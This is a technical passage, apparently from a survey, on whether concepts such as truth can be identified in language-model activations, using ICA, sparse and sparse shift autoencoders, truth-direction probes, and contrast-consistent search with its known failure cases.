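If only a linear map remains unknown, linear ICA is the obvious way to remove it. Nelson and colleagues prove that whitening followed by ICA turns approximate agreement up to a linear map into approximate agreement up to order and sign. An original error of ε becomes Kε + K′ε², where K and K′ depend on the spread of the activations and on the ICA method.

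They tested this on two separately trained copies of Pythia-160M, a small open language model. The table gives the average error after alignment as a share of the diameter of the activation space. The error is measured the same way as for ResNet-18 earlier.

| Alignment | Remaining error |
|---|---|
| Best reordering of coordinates | 0.219 |
| ICA in each model | 0.202 |
| Best rotation | 0.150 |
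| Best linear map | 0.131 |

ICA achieved a quarter of the best rotation's improvement in the language model and nearly 60 per cent of it in masked autoencoders, which learn by filling in hidden parts of images. Even the best linear map left a sizeable error in the language model, so its activations were less tightly determined than the theory of identical predictions would suggest.

Better agreement would still not mean that the axes were concepts. ICA requires independent factors, but concepts in text are rarely independent, since topic, tone and vocabulary tend to vary together. There are also probably far more concepts than entries in an activation, which is the overcomplete case, as in the example of three coins and two measurements.

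### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder relies on the idea that few concepts are active in any one text. It approximates an activation x by Dz + b. The columns of D, called atoms, far outnumber the dimensions of x, but only a few entries of the code z are non-zero. In the popular TopK design, the encoder multiplies x by a matrix and keeps the k largest entries of the result. Researchers hope that each atom will be the vector for one concept.

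Sparsity alone cannot guarantee that an activation has a unique code. Suppose the atoms include (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). If a code may have two non-zero entries, the third atom alone and the sum of the first two both reconstruct the activation (1, 1) perfectly.

Dictionary learning, an older field that studies the same decomposition, excludes such ambiguities with conditions on D. The best known is the restricted isometry property,

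(1 − δ)‖z‖² ≤ ‖Dz‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖z‖²,

for a small δ and every sufficiently sparse z. It requires every small group of atoms to be nearly perpendicular. Two atoms of length one at an angle of 26 degrees violate it badly. If z gives them the weights 1 and −1, then ‖z‖² is 2 but ‖Dz‖² is only 0.2, so δ must be at least 0.9. Exchanging one of these atoms for the other barely changes the reconstruction, and a little noise can hide the difference. Checking the property is also impractical for large dictionaries, since even 1,000 atoms form more than 166 million groups of three.

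*Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations* (Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues, 2026) argues that concepts such as truthfulness and harmlessness are too correlated to satisfy these conditions. "Correlated" could mean that the concepts have nearly parallel vectors, which violates the restricted isometry property. It could also mean that they often occur in the same texts, whatever the angle between their vectors, in which case an autoencoder can save an entry in the code by using one atom for both.

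Sparse autoencoders also differ between training runs. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) calls a sparse autoencoder identifiable if separate runs give nearly the same atoms and codes, up to order and sign. Earlier studies had found settings in which the atoms were fairly stable but the codes were not. The paper proves that the codes can differ even when the dictionary is fixed, because for some dictionaries two encoders can reconstruct the data equally well while activating different atoms.

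They attribute the instability to three features of the usual design. Codes cannot be negative, so dictionaries contain pairs of opposite atoms. Nothing keeps atoms that occur together sufficiently distinct. The encoder is usually too simple to find the best sparse code, even when the dictionary is known.

Their version allows negative entries and requires atoms to be nearly perpendicular only within the combinations that occur in the data. Unlike the full property, this is easy to measure in a trained model. They prove that atoms and codes are then nearly identifiable if, among other conditions, reconstruction is accurate and no two atoms always occur together. In their experiments, this version was more stable than the TopK design and reconstructed activations more accurately. Atoms that agree between runs could still be mixtures of concepts.

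### Sparse differences between activations

Joshi and colleagues look for sparsity in the differences between activations. In one of their examples, a pair consists of the phrases "pretty pink round matte frame" and "ugly grey round metallic frame". Five concepts describe each phrase, but only three of them differ. If the linear representation hypothesis holds, subtracting one activation from the other gives

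δz = Aδc,

where δc lists the changes in the concepts. Concepts that stay the same within the pair drop out. If V is the set of concepts that change in at least some pairs, only the columns of A for those concepts matter, and Joshi and colleagues call this submatrix A_V. The activations may encode far more concepts than they have dimensions, as long as V is small enough.

The pairs resemble the image pairs of the previous section, in which an unknown subset of factors changed, but here the mixing is linear and the concepts need not be independent. A sparse shift autoencoder encodes each difference δz with one linear layer, r, and reconstructs it with another, q. Training minimises the reconstruction error

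E‖δz − q(r(δz))‖²

while keeping the average number of non-zero entries in r(δz) at or below a limit β. The theory makes four assumptions:

- Activations are linear in the concepts.
- Different changes in the concepts of V produce different changes in the activations. This requires V to have no more concepts than the activations have dimensions.
- The changes span all directions, so no combination of concepts stays fixed in every pair.
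- For each concept, the pairs that leave it unchanged include, between them, changes in every other concept. The sizes of the changes also vary continuously, even when several concepts change together.

The fourth assumption can hold even if all but one of the concepts in V change in every pair, provided that the concept that stays fixed differs between pairs. It therefore does not require pairs in which only one concept changes. It fails if two concepts always change together, as colour and gloss do in the earlier example.

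The first proposition needs only the first three assumptions and no limit on the number of non-zero entries. Let R and Q be the matrices of the encoder and decoder, ignoring constant shifts. Perfect reconstruction means that QRA_Vδ = A_Vδ for every change δ in the concepts of V. Since these changes span all directions, QRA_V = A_V. RA_V therefore loses no information and, because it is square, is invertible. The encoder recovers the changes in the concepts up to this unknown matrix.

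This is again linear identifiability, which is not enough for steering because each column of the decoder may combine the vectors of several concepts. Adding one column to an activation could therefore change all of those concepts.

The second proposition adds the fourth assumption and sets β to the true average number of concepts that change. The encoder's output is Bδ, where B is the unknown matrix. Because the sizes of the changes vary continuously, a weighted sum of them is almost never exactly zero, so an output is non-zero whenever any concept it depends on changes. Since B is invertible, we can match each output with a different concept that it depends on. Each output is then non-zero at least as often as its matched concept changes, and the limit β prevents it from being non-zero more often. So an output cannot depend on any concept that ever changes while its matched concept stays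 fixed. By the fourth assumption, every other concept sometimes does this, so each output depends only on its matched concept. The encoder therefore recovers each change separately, up to order and scale, and each column of the decoder steers one concept.

The continuity requirement is easy to overlook. Suppose two concepts can each go up or down by exactly one unit, and both change in 70 per cent of pairs. When both change, either their sum or their difference stays the same. The table counts the non-zero entries for the true concepts and for an encoder that returns their sum and difference.

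| | True concepts | Sum and difference, changes of one unit | Sum and difference, changes of varying size |
|---|---|---|---|
| One concept changes (30% of pairs) | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Both change (70% of pairs) | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Average | 1.7 | 1.3 | 2.0 |

With changes of one unit, the entangled solution is sparser than the true one and easily stays within the limit of 1.7. Joshi and colleagues note that their assumption fails, among other cases, when changes can take only finitely many values. This is true of any concept with only two values, including truth if every statement is either true or false.

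### Experiments with sparse shifts

Users of the method do not know β or the number of concepts in V, so Joshi and colleagues choose settings by how well separate training runs agree. They also replace the count of non-zero entries, which is hard to optimise, with the sum of absolute values. They suggest that texts could be paired at random. This would make data easy to collect, but almost every concept would then differ in some pair, and V could easily contain more concepts than there are dimensions.

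They tested the method on the final activations of Gemma-2-2B, an open model from Google. The score in the table is the mean correlation between the true concepts and the features that match them best, so 1 would be perfect. The middle column gives the best result among four ordinary sparse autoencoders.

| Pairs | Sparse shift autoencoder | Best ordinary sparse autoencoder | Probe trained on labels |
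|---|---|---|---|
| English and French words | 0.91 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| Words differing in gender, language or both | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.86 |
| English words with French or German translations | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.77 |
| TruthfulQA (questions that invite false answers) | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.78 |
| Sycophancy | 0.71 | 0.63 | 1.00 |
| Refusal | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.90 |
| Biographies | 0.82 | 0.78 | 0.97 |

The sparse shift autoencoder has its clearest advantage in the third row, where the two kinds of translation are correlated. That advantage nearly disappeared on the smaller model Pythia-70M, where it scored 0.71 and an existing sparse autoencoder scored 0.70. On sycophancy in that model, it scored lower than all four ordinary sparse autoencoders.

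Several of these tests also provide little evidence about the second proposition. Only one concept changes in the first row and in TruthfulQA, so there are no concepts to separate from each other. The word pairs with two concepts are a better test, but Joshi and colleagues describe those concepts as binary contrasts, which do not satisfy the continuity requirement. Success on those pairs is evidence that the method can work even when the assumptions of its theorem do not hold.

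The results also depended on knowing how many concepts to look for. With as many outputs as concepts, identifiability scores were 0.99 on the word pairs and 0.93 on TruthfulQA. With more outputs, the scores fell to between 0.69 and 0.76, although steering moved activations closer to their targets. Joshi and colleagues take the better steering as a reason to use large encoders in practice, but the results also show that their measures of identifiability and steering can move in opposite directions.

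In another test, they used words for occupations to learn a direction for translation into French, then applied it to words for household objects. It transferred well, whereas directions from ordinary sparse autoencoders did no better than simple baselines. They also steered Gemma towards female pronouns in stories about professions such as chief executive, using the decoder column that correlated most strongly with gender labels. The theorem covers separating the concepts but not naming them, so someone has to identify them by using labels or by trying each direction and seeing what changes in the model's text.

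### A test with four known concepts

In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, Mueller, Lee, Joshi and colleagues (2025) built a data set in which each sentence has a label for voice (active or passive), tense (present or past), sentiment (positive, neutral or negative) and domain (news, science, fantasy or other). They used a grammar with random choices to generate 382,459 training sentences and 1,007 test sentences.

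They then raised the correlation between particular values, such as positive sentiment and the science domain, by repeating sentences that contained both. At each step they trained probes and several kinds of sparse autoencoder on activations from Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B. A method that had learned the separate concepts should score equally well at every level of correlation.

Probes recovered the concepts better than the sparse autoencoders up to a correlation of 0.9, usually by a wide margin, though the probes' scores began to fall once the correlation passed 0.5. Sparse shift autoencoders and TopK autoencoders did best among the methods without labels. The scores of sparse shift autoencoders stayed steady even at a correlation of 1.0, which Mueller and colleagues write that the theory predicts. But the second proposition requires each concept to change in some pairs without the other,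 so it gives no guarantee for two concepts that always change together.

Individual features usually responded to only one concept, but each concept was spread over many features. The single best feature for a concept therefore captures only part of it, and a probe's accuracy generally kept improving until it used about ten features. So the autoencoders often came closer to a linear guarantee than to one feature per concept.

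Mueller and colleagues then steered the models by setting the feature that correlated most strongly with a concept to five times its usual maximum. They used probes on the final layer to measure what changed. The intended concept generally moved in the right direction, but several unrelated concepts moved too. They scored selectivity as the size of the intended effect divided by the combined size of the effects on the other concepts. The table gives the averages.

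| Model | Correlation in training data | ReLU autoencoder | TopK autoencoder | Sparse shift autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 0.1 | 0.29 | 0.84 | 0.29 |
| Pythia-70M | 0.9 | 0.31 | 0.53 | 0.50 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.37 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.9 | 0.29 | 0.67 | 0.36 |

The score divides by a sum over several other concepts, so it can fall below 1 even when no other concept moved more than the intended one. Still, the sparse shift autoencoder was less selective on average than the TopK autoencoder in all four settings, although only the sparse shift autoencoder has a theorem that guarantees one steering direction per concept. Its best single features did better, with selectivity as high as 1.29, so it did isolate some concepts.

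When Mueller and colleagues steered two features together, the sum of their separate effects predicted the result almost exactly, explaining at least 98 per cent of the variance, so the side effects did not come from interactions between features. One would expect this if each steering vector were a linear mixture of several concepts. Another possible explanation, which they take from earlier work, is that the features that detect a concept in the input are mostly different from those that control it in the output. In that case, steering a feature that accurately tracks a concept in the input might not control that concept in the output.

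## Truth in activations: supervised evidence and the search with contrast pairs

A search for a truth feature assumes that the activations contain a single truth factor. Researchers can test this with labeled statements, because if there is only one factor, a probe trained on one kind of true and false statement should also work on other kinds. Some of the studies below score probes by AUC, the probability that a random true statement gets a higher score than a random false one. An AUC of 1 is perfect, 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 0 means that every false statement scores higher than every true one.

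### Truth and negation

Probes trained on sentences such as "Paris is in France" often fail on sentences such as "Paris is not in France". Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler proposed an explanation in 2024. Let v be 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and let r be 1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. The part of an activation that depends on truth is then roughly

v·t_G + v·r·t_P,

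where t_G is a general truth direction and t_P is a direction whose meaning depends on polarity, that is, on whether the sentence contains a negation.

| Statement | v | r | v·r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Paris is in Spain | −1 | 1 | −1 |
| Paris is not in France | −1 | −1 | 1 |
| Paris is not in Spain | 1 | −1 | −1 |

The product v·r is 1 in both sentences about France, so t_P tracks whether the city and the country match, regardless of what the sentence asserts about them.

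In affirmative statements r is always 1, so a probe trained only on them cannot separate the two directions and learns roughly t_G + t_P. If the directions are perpendicular, this probe gives a negated statement the score v(‖t_G‖² − ‖t_P‖²). It therefore classifies negated statements correctly if t_G is longer, and swaps true and false if t_P is longer.

*Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* reports both cases in a single model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which has 32 layers. At layer 7, t_P accounted for about 38 per cent of the truth-related variance and t_G for about 10 per cent. Between layers 4 and 10, probes trained on affirmative statements about cities were almost perfect on such statements but had an AUC near 0 on negated ones. At layer 12, the layer that Bürger and colleagues had studied, each direction accounted for about a third of the variance. By the middle layers t_G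 dominated, and the same kind of probe also worked on negated statements. The two-dimensional description therefore seems to apply to one stage of the model's processing, and a researcher who probes only an early layer can mistake a direction that tracks whether two names belong together for one that tracks truth.

### One truth direction or several

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad question whether truth and falsehood are two ends of one axis. They trained separate probes for "true", "false" and "neither" on 16 open models, using statements about cities, medicines and word meanings. The "neither" statements were about invented entities, such as a city called Staakess. The effective rank of the "true" and "false" directions averaged 1.93, where 1 would mean the directions were exact opposites and 2 would mean they were perpendicular.

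This result is weaker evidence against a single axis than it looks, because each probe had to separate one class from both of the others. Suppose that true statements lie on average at (1, 0), false ones at (−1, 0) and statements about invented entities at (0, 3). Truth then has a single, horizontal axis. But the difference between the mean of the true statements and the mean of the rest is (1.5, −1.5), and for the false statements it is (−1.5, −1.5), so the two directions are perpendicular. The same study also found that ordinary two-class probes often confidently label statements about invented entities as true or false, and that finding does not depend on this geometry.

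The truth direction also depends on the kind of task. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* covers simple facts, arithmetic, and counting claims such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by a list of five cities. A probe trained on claims about two cities had an AUC of only 0.57 on lists of five, while one trained on lists of five reached 0.82, so the activations did contain the information, but in a different direction.

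Putting the question "Is the following correct?" before a simple fact made the truth direction almost perpendicular to the direction for the bare statement. Different wordings of the instruction gave closely aligned directions. Instructions also helped some probes transfer. A probe trained on sums with two operations had an average AUC of 0.96 on simple facts with instructions, but transferred poorly without them.

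*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) makes the broadest comparison. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues trained probes on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, one for each of five types of statement: definitional, empirical, logical, fictional and ethical. Each probe worked well on the other four types, but the probes had an AUC of about 0.55 on each of two datasets of lying. In the sycophancy data, the model changes its answer to a science question to agree with a user who claims expertise. In the "expectation-inverted" data, the prompt asks the model to pretend to be dishonest, so a true statement counts as the lie.

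A probe trained on all the data together did well on every part of it, so Ying and colleagues conclude that general truth directions exist alongside specialised ones. But the general direction can't track whether a statement is true, because in the expectation-inverted data the statements labelled honest are the false ones. It is closer to a direction for honesty in context.

A joint probe can also succeed when the domains share no common factor. If each domain had its own truth direction, and these directions were perpendicular to each other, their sum would classify every domain correctly. Ying and colleagues raise this possibility to explain a steering experiment on a smaller Llama model. Steering along specialised directions widened the gap in log-probability between right and wrong answers by 0.05 on average, while steering along the general direction narrowed it by 0.07. Both effects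 are small, and the test used factual questions, which favours directions learned from facts.

Probes trained on labelled data find a good deal of shared structure among plain factual statements and much less beyond them. A search without labels may have several candidates for the truth factor, and which one it finds can depend on the layer, the prompt and the choice of statements.

### Contrast-consistent search

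*Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) presents the best-known label-free method, contrast-consistent search (CCS). CCS relies on the fact that the answer to a clear question cannot be both "Yes" and "No", so the probabilities of the two answers should add up to one. Burns and colleagues thought that few features in a language model other than truth would behave this way.

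CCS starts from contrast pairs. For the question "Are cats mammals?", x⁺ is the question followed by "Yes" and x⁻ is the question followed by "No". The method doesn't require knowing which answer is correct. The pair theorems discussed earlier mainly recover what two views share, whereas CCS looks for something that changes within every pair.

The answer word also changes within every pair, and it is much easier to detect than truth. CCS therefore normalises the activations by subtracting the mean of all the "Yes" activations from each "Yes" activation, and the mean of all the "No" activations from each "No" activation. A linear probe then turns each normalised activation φ into a probability,

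p = σ(θ·φ + b),

where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Writing p⁺ and p⁻ for the probabilities that the probe gives to x⁺ and x⁻, training minimises the average over all pairs of

[p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)².

The consistency term, on the left, is zero when the two probabilities add up to one. A probe that always gives 0.5 would also make it zero, so the confidence term, on the right, penalises such a probe. If p⁺ = 0.9 and p⁻ = 0.2, the loss is 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, and if both are 0.5 it is 0 + 0.25 = 0.25. After training, the probe's estimated probability that the answer is "Yes" is the average of p⁺ and 1 − p⁻.

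Burns and colleagues tested CCS on ten data sets. Averaged over five models, CCS was right 71.2 per cent of the time. Asking the models directly, with a correction for bias towards one answer, gave 67.2 per cent, and a probe trained on labels gave 83.7 per cent. They also put wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt. For one model, UnifiedQA, this cut the accuracy of direct answers from 80.4 to 70.9 per cent, while CCS went from 82.1 to 83.8 per cent. This was encouraging because CCS is meant to find what a model represents as true even when its output is false.

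The method still involves some supervision. The loss doesn't determine which side of the probe means "Yes", so Burns and colleagues reported the better of the two readings. They also describe a way to settle this, in principle, without labels. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) adds that someone has to build a data set with clear positive and negative cases.

### Any yes-or-no property has zero loss

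Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that the loss does not favour truth. Let h be any property of the question that is either 1 or 0, and take a probe with p⁺ = h and p⁻ = 1 − h. The consistency term is

[h − (1 − (1 − h))]² = [h − h]² = 0.

The confidence term, min(h, 1 − h)², is also zero because either h or 1 − h is always zero. The loss is therefore as low as it can be, and the probe's final answer is the average of h and 1 − (1 − h), which is h.

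The table applies this to two properties, "the correct answer is yes" and "the question mentions an animal". Each cell gives p⁺ and p⁻.

| Question | Truth | Mentions an animal | Loss of either probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Are cats mammals? | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 0 |
| Are sharks mammals? | 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 0 |
| Is Paris in France? | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 0 |
| Is Paris in Spain? | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 0 |

The animal probe's answers are always consistent and fully confident, but only two of the four are correct. Adding more questions would not help, because both losses would stay at zero.

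Real probes never output exactly 0 or 1, so a second theorem covers imperfect ones. It uses a symmetric confidence term, the square of the smallest of p⁺, p⁻, 1 − p⁺ and 1 − p⁻. Replacing p⁺ and p⁻ by 1 − p⁺ and 1 − p⁻ on any set of questions leaves a trained probe's loss unchanged. The quantity p⁺ + p⁻ − 1 changes sign, so its square stays the same, and the confidence term still uses the same four numbers. For example, (0.9, 0.2) becomes (0.1, 0.8), and both have a loss of 0.01 + 0.01. By choosing the set, one can therefore turn any probe into a probe for any yes-or-no property without changing the loss.

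Farquhar and colleagues compare this result with the 2019 impossibility theorem for disentanglement. Both results concern which solutions a criterion allows, and something else has to determine which one training finds. A low loss therefore can't justify describing the output of a CCS probe as the model's internal estimate of the truth, although *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models* (2025) still describes it that way.

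### Bananas, Alice and the companies

Farquhar and colleagues then tested which features the probes found in practice. They mainly used Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, and trained 50 CCS probes from different random starts in each setting. In one experiment, the task was to judge whether a film review was positive, and each prompt ended with either "Banana" or "Shed", chosen at random. Accuracy on the reviews fell to chance, and many probes instead distinguished "Banana" from "Shed" with 100 per cent accuracy.

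In a more realistic version, the prompt included the opinion of a character called Alice, such as "Alice thinks it is positive", again chosen at random. The probes predicted Alice's opinion, not the sentiment of the review. Farquhar and colleagues caution that the feature may only track whether the word "positive" or "negative" at the end matches the one in Alice's sentence, rather than represent an opinion.

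In a third experiment, the prompt did not include Alice's opinion on the question. The task was to name the topic of a text, and according to the examples in the prompt, Alice is an anti-capitalist who always gives the wrong answer when the topic is a company. Almost half of the CCS probes gave Alice's wrong answer for companies, though they did fairly well on other topics. This case is the most worrying because the model had to infer whether Alice's habit of avoiding the answer "company" applied to the new text.

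The effects vary between models. Alice's view affected the instruction-tuned model T5-FLAN-XXL only when the prompt repeated it several times. In *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024), Laurito, Maiya and colleagues found weaker effects of Alice's stated opinion and could not reproduce the result about companies on three other models.

If the loss does not favour truth, why did CCS often find it? In *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, Schouten and Bloem (2025) tested CCS on Llama-2-7b, removing each term of the loss in turn. The table gives average accuracies over 30 random starts.

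| Data set | Both terms | Confidence only | Consistency only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons of numbers | 100% | 100% | 66% |
| Cities and countries | 99% | 98% | 70% |
| Amazon reviews | 93% | 94% | 67% |
| Film reviews | 87% | 81% | 60% |

Logical consistency, the property that motivated the method, contributes little here. The confidence term mostly determines which direction the probe finds, by pushing it towards directions along which the activations vary a lot. In these data sets, truth, or the sentiment that stands in for it, happens to be one of the most prominent differences within a pair. Farquhar and colleagues likewise found that CCS agreed with principal component analysis, which ignores consistency, more often than independent methods of the same accuracy would.

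### What a linear probe can use

A defender of CCS can reply that the theorem allows any probe, while the probe CCS uses is linear and can read only what the activations encode linearly. This makes the rivals much rarer. Let a be 1 if the answer shown is "Yes" and −1 if it is "No", and let h now be 1 or −1. If the model encodes a and h in separate directions, normalisation removes a, and h is the same in both halves of the pair. A probe that reads h then has p⁺ = p⁻, so it is consistent only if both equal 0.5.

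To get a low loss, the probe needs a feature that flips when the answer flips, in a direction that depends on h. That feature is the product a·h, the exclusive-or (XOR) of the two properties. No weighted sum of a and h can separate the cases a·h = 1 from the cases a·h = −1, since any such sum has the same average over both, so the model has to encode the product as a separate feature. There is a reason for it to encode truth, which is the product of the answer shown and the correct answer, but no obvious reason to encode whether the answer is "Yes" exactly when the question mentions an animal.

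Marks (2024), in *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features*, set out to refute the claim that models encode such combinations anyway, but ended up supporting it after finding that linear probes could read the exclusive-or of seemingly unrelated features from LLaMA-2-13B. The evidence is uneven, though. A commenter on the post who tried a similar test on another model reached over 90 per cent accuracy on the separate features but at most 75 per cent on their combination. Another comment notes that a probe can reach about 75 per cent by computing "or", which agrees with exclusive-or in three of four cases and does not need a separate direction.

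One explanation in that discussion is interference, where a model encodes one feature slightly differently when another is present. CCS needs only a little interference, as a small example shows. Suppose one coordinate of the activation records the answer word, but a bit more strongly after "Banana" than after "Shed". Each cell gives the coordinate's value before and after normalisation, with the two words equally common.

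| Word at the end | Answer "positive" | Answer "negative" |
|---|---|---|
| Banana | 5 → 0.5 | −5 → −0.5 |
| Shed | 4 → −0.5 | −4 → 0.5 |

The mean for "positive" is 4.5 and the mean for "negative" is −4.5. Subtracting each mean from its own group leaves a coordinate that changes sign within every pair and whose sign depends on the random word. A probe that puts a large weight on this coordinate has almost no loss. Laurito and colleagues derive the same effect for any property that changes how a model encodes the answer.

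In a toy network described in *Compressed Computation* (2025), reading the exclusive-or of two features takes a weight vector about 2.4 times as long as reading one of them, based on the published coefficients. A labelled probe with a penalty on large weights would therefore tend to ignore such by-products. The difference in length protects CCS less, because CCS already excludes features that stay the same within a pair. It may find either truth or another combination, depending on which is more prominent.

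In the experiments with inserted words, the probes that separated "Banana" from "Shed" were linear, so the model must have encoded the combination they used.

A rival can also arise without any inserted text. In *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction*, Vicidomini (2026) studied pairs of sentences that differ in one word, with one true and the other false. Some pairs were affirmative and others negated. Vicidomini subtracted one activation from the other in each pair and computed the direction along which these differences were largest. This method doesn't require labels for which sentence is true, because swapping the sentences only reverses the difference d, which leaves the matrix ddᵀ and the resulting direction unchanged.

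In the small model Qwen2.5-1.5B, the direction the method found had a cosine of 0.959 with t_P and 0.157 with t_G. The differences are 2(t_G + t_P) for affirmative pairs and 2(t_G − t_P) for negated ones, so the method returns whichever of t_G and t_P is longer. Here that was t_P, which encodes whether the two names belong together, the exclusive-or of truth and negation. A truth direction fitted to affirmative statements alone had an AUC of 0.981 on new affirmative statements and 0.079 on negated ones.

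The reply narrows the rivals from every conceivable property to those that a model encodes in combination with the answer. But nobody knows how many such properties a large model encodes, and at least some are more prominent than truth.

### Cluster normalisation

The example with "Banana" and "Shed" suggests subtracting the means separately for each word. Within the "Banana" pairs, the mean for "positive" is 5, so subtracting it removes the unwanted coordinate completely. But a user would not normally know which word or other property to look for.

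Laurito and colleagues find the groups automatically. They average the two activations in each pair, which cancels most of what differs between "Yes" and "No", and cluster the averages. They then normalise within each cluster and train the probe as usual. The table gives accuracies for Mistral-7B. CommonClaim is a set of true and false statements, many of them based on common misconceptions. The "professor" prompt attributes the answers to a careful Professor Smith.

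| Test | CCS | CCS with clusters | Probe with labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews with random words | 53% | 77% | 94% |
| Film reviews with Alice's opinion | 56% | 77% | 85% |
| CommonClaim, plain prompt | 66% | 65% | 81% |
| CommonClaim, professor prompt | 76% | 76% | 81% |

The method helps a good deal against inserted distractions but does not change the gap between the plain and professor prompts. Laurito and colleagues say that it does not separate a model's knowledge from a simulated character's.

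It also relies on two assumptions. The unwanted property must be prominent enough to form clusters, so a subtle one will not be removed, and the cluster means must contain no information about truth. The second assumption could fail because a model might well compute the correct answer while processing the question, before it reaches "Yes" or "No", and both activations could then contain that answer. If the clusters separated questions whose answer is yes from questions whose answer is no, every "Yes" in the first cluster would be true and every "No" false, so subtracting the means would remove truth along with the unwanted property. Laurito and colleagues think this does not happen in practice, but they list it as an open question.

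### Other repairs

Schouten and Bloem object to the way the confidence term rewards high variance as such. What matters, they argue, is how strongly a feature flips within pairs compared with how much it varies overall. For a direction w, one of their versions maximises

−Σ (w·φ⁺)(w·φ⁻),

where φ⁺ and φ⁻ are the two normalised activations in a pair. The sum is large when the two halves project far to opposite sides. Maximising it over directions of length one is an eigenvalue problem, which has an exact solution and needs no random start. On the statements about cities, probing at the full stop, this reached 99 per cent accuracy, compared with 51 per cent for the top principal component of the differences. Opposition within pairs is therefore a useful signal, even if the original consistency term exploits it badly.

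The method also returns a list of directions, each with a score. If one score is much higher than the rest, the pairs probably differ in a single feature. On COPA, a data set about everyday causes and effects, two scores stood out. The top direction tracked whether an answer described something pleasant, such as guests being gracious, or unpleasant, such as guests going hungry. The second direction predicted the correct answer with 70 per cent accuracy, slightly better than the best CCS probe.

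This is a useful warning sign, but it took labels and reading the examples to identify what each direction represented. A single high score would not have identified the direction either, because the one feature that the pairs isolate could be Alice's opinion.

Schouten and Bloem also applied the method to sets of four statements about each city, which named either the right or the wrong country, with or without negation. The three leading directions corresponded to truth, to whether the city and country match, and to negation. Deliberately varying a rival feature can thus give it a separate direction, but only if researchers have already identified that feature.

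Belrose and colleagues (2024) propose another repair, which also requires the probe to give the same answer to different wordings of a question and can use some labels. The wording requirement assumes that rival features depend on surface details, which is reasonable for "Banana" and "Shed" but less so for a feature that represents what Alice believes, since her view of a film does not change when someone rephrases the question. Farquhar and colleagues expect the same difficulty with any further consistency property, because representing the beliefs of many different people helps a model predict human text, and those beliefs are largely consistent too.

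## Which conditions could single out truth

Consistency between opposite answers cannot single out truth, because any coherent set of beliefs is consistent in this way. The identifiability theorems rely on other conditions, such as independence or sparse changes. One of these could single out truth only if truth meets it and the closest alternatives do not. Activations contain only what the model represents, so a truth feature here is one that tracks whether the model represents a statement as true.

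### Independence

Suppose a model encodes two properties of each statement along different directions. The first, T, is 1 if the model represents the statement as true and −1 if the model represents it as false. The second, B, is 1 if the model represents the statement as a popular belief and −1 if it does not. Each property is 1 for half of the statements, and the two are equal for 90 per cent of them.

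| Kind of statement | Share | T | B | T + B | T − B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True and believed | 45% | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| False and disbelieved | 45% | −1 | −1 | −2 | 0 |
| True but disbelieved | 5% | 1 | −1 | 0 | 2 |
| False but believed | 5% | −1 | 1 | 0 | −2 |

ICA cannot return both T and B, because its outputs are always uncorrelated and T and B have a correlation of 0.8. It can return T + B and T − B, which are uncorrelated. Forré gives an excess kurtosis of (1 − 6p)/(2p) for a variable that takes two opposite values with probability p each and is otherwise zero. The excess kurtosis is therefore 7 for T − B, where p = 0.05, and about −1.89 for T + B, where p = 0.45. T and B each have an excess kurtosis of −2.

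A search for the largest absolute kurtosis therefore first finds T − B, which is nonzero only when truth and popular belief disagree. It then finds T + B, which has the same sign as truth when popular belief is right and is zero when it is wrong. The guarantee that such a search finds the factors assumes they are independent, but truth and popular belief are not independent here.

The outcome depends on how often T and B agree. If they agree in a fraction a of cases, the excess kurtosis of T − B is 1/(1 − a) − 3. This exceeds 2 when a is above 80 per cent, and the search then finds T − B first. Below that, it first finds either T or B, which tie, and its second output is what remains of the other after whitening removes the part they share. The search returns both T and B only when a is 50 per cent, where they are independent.

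Researchers could create that independence by using equal numbers of all four kinds of statement. Sturgeon and colleagues did something similar for historical figures, with 120 statements for each combination of "true today" and "accepted in the figure's era". But sorting statements this way requires truth labels, and unsorted text is unlikely to meet the condition. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) points out that natural text confounds truth with style, topic and how often a claim appears.

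Allowing nonlinear factors does not help single out truth. Let E = T·B, the product of truth and popular belief, which is 1 when popular belief is correct. E is independent of T and also of B, and E together with either one determines the other. We can therefore describe popular belief as truth with occasional errors, or truth as popular belief with occasional errors, and both descriptions satisfy the independence condition.

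### Two values

A different search keeps the assumption that T and B have two values and drops independence. As Forré notes, only a variable with two equally likely values reaches the minimum excess kurtosis of −2. In the example, the whitened direction at angle t from T + B has an excess kurtosis of

cos⁴t/0.9 + sin⁴t/0.1 − 3.

Kurtosis reaches its minimum of −2 along T and B, which lie 18.4 degrees on either side of T + B. Searching for the lowest kurtosis instead of the largest absolute kurtosis therefore finds both T and B, even though they are strongly correlated.

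*Learning Binary Latent Variable Models* (Jaffe, Weiss and colleagues, 2018) proves a more general result for factors that take the values 0 and 1. The factors may depend on each other in any way, and the two values need not be equally common. The data are a linear mixture of the factors, with at least as many dimensions as there are factors. Without noise, the data determine the factors up to order if no weighted sum of the factors, apart from the factors themselves, takes only the values 0 and 1.

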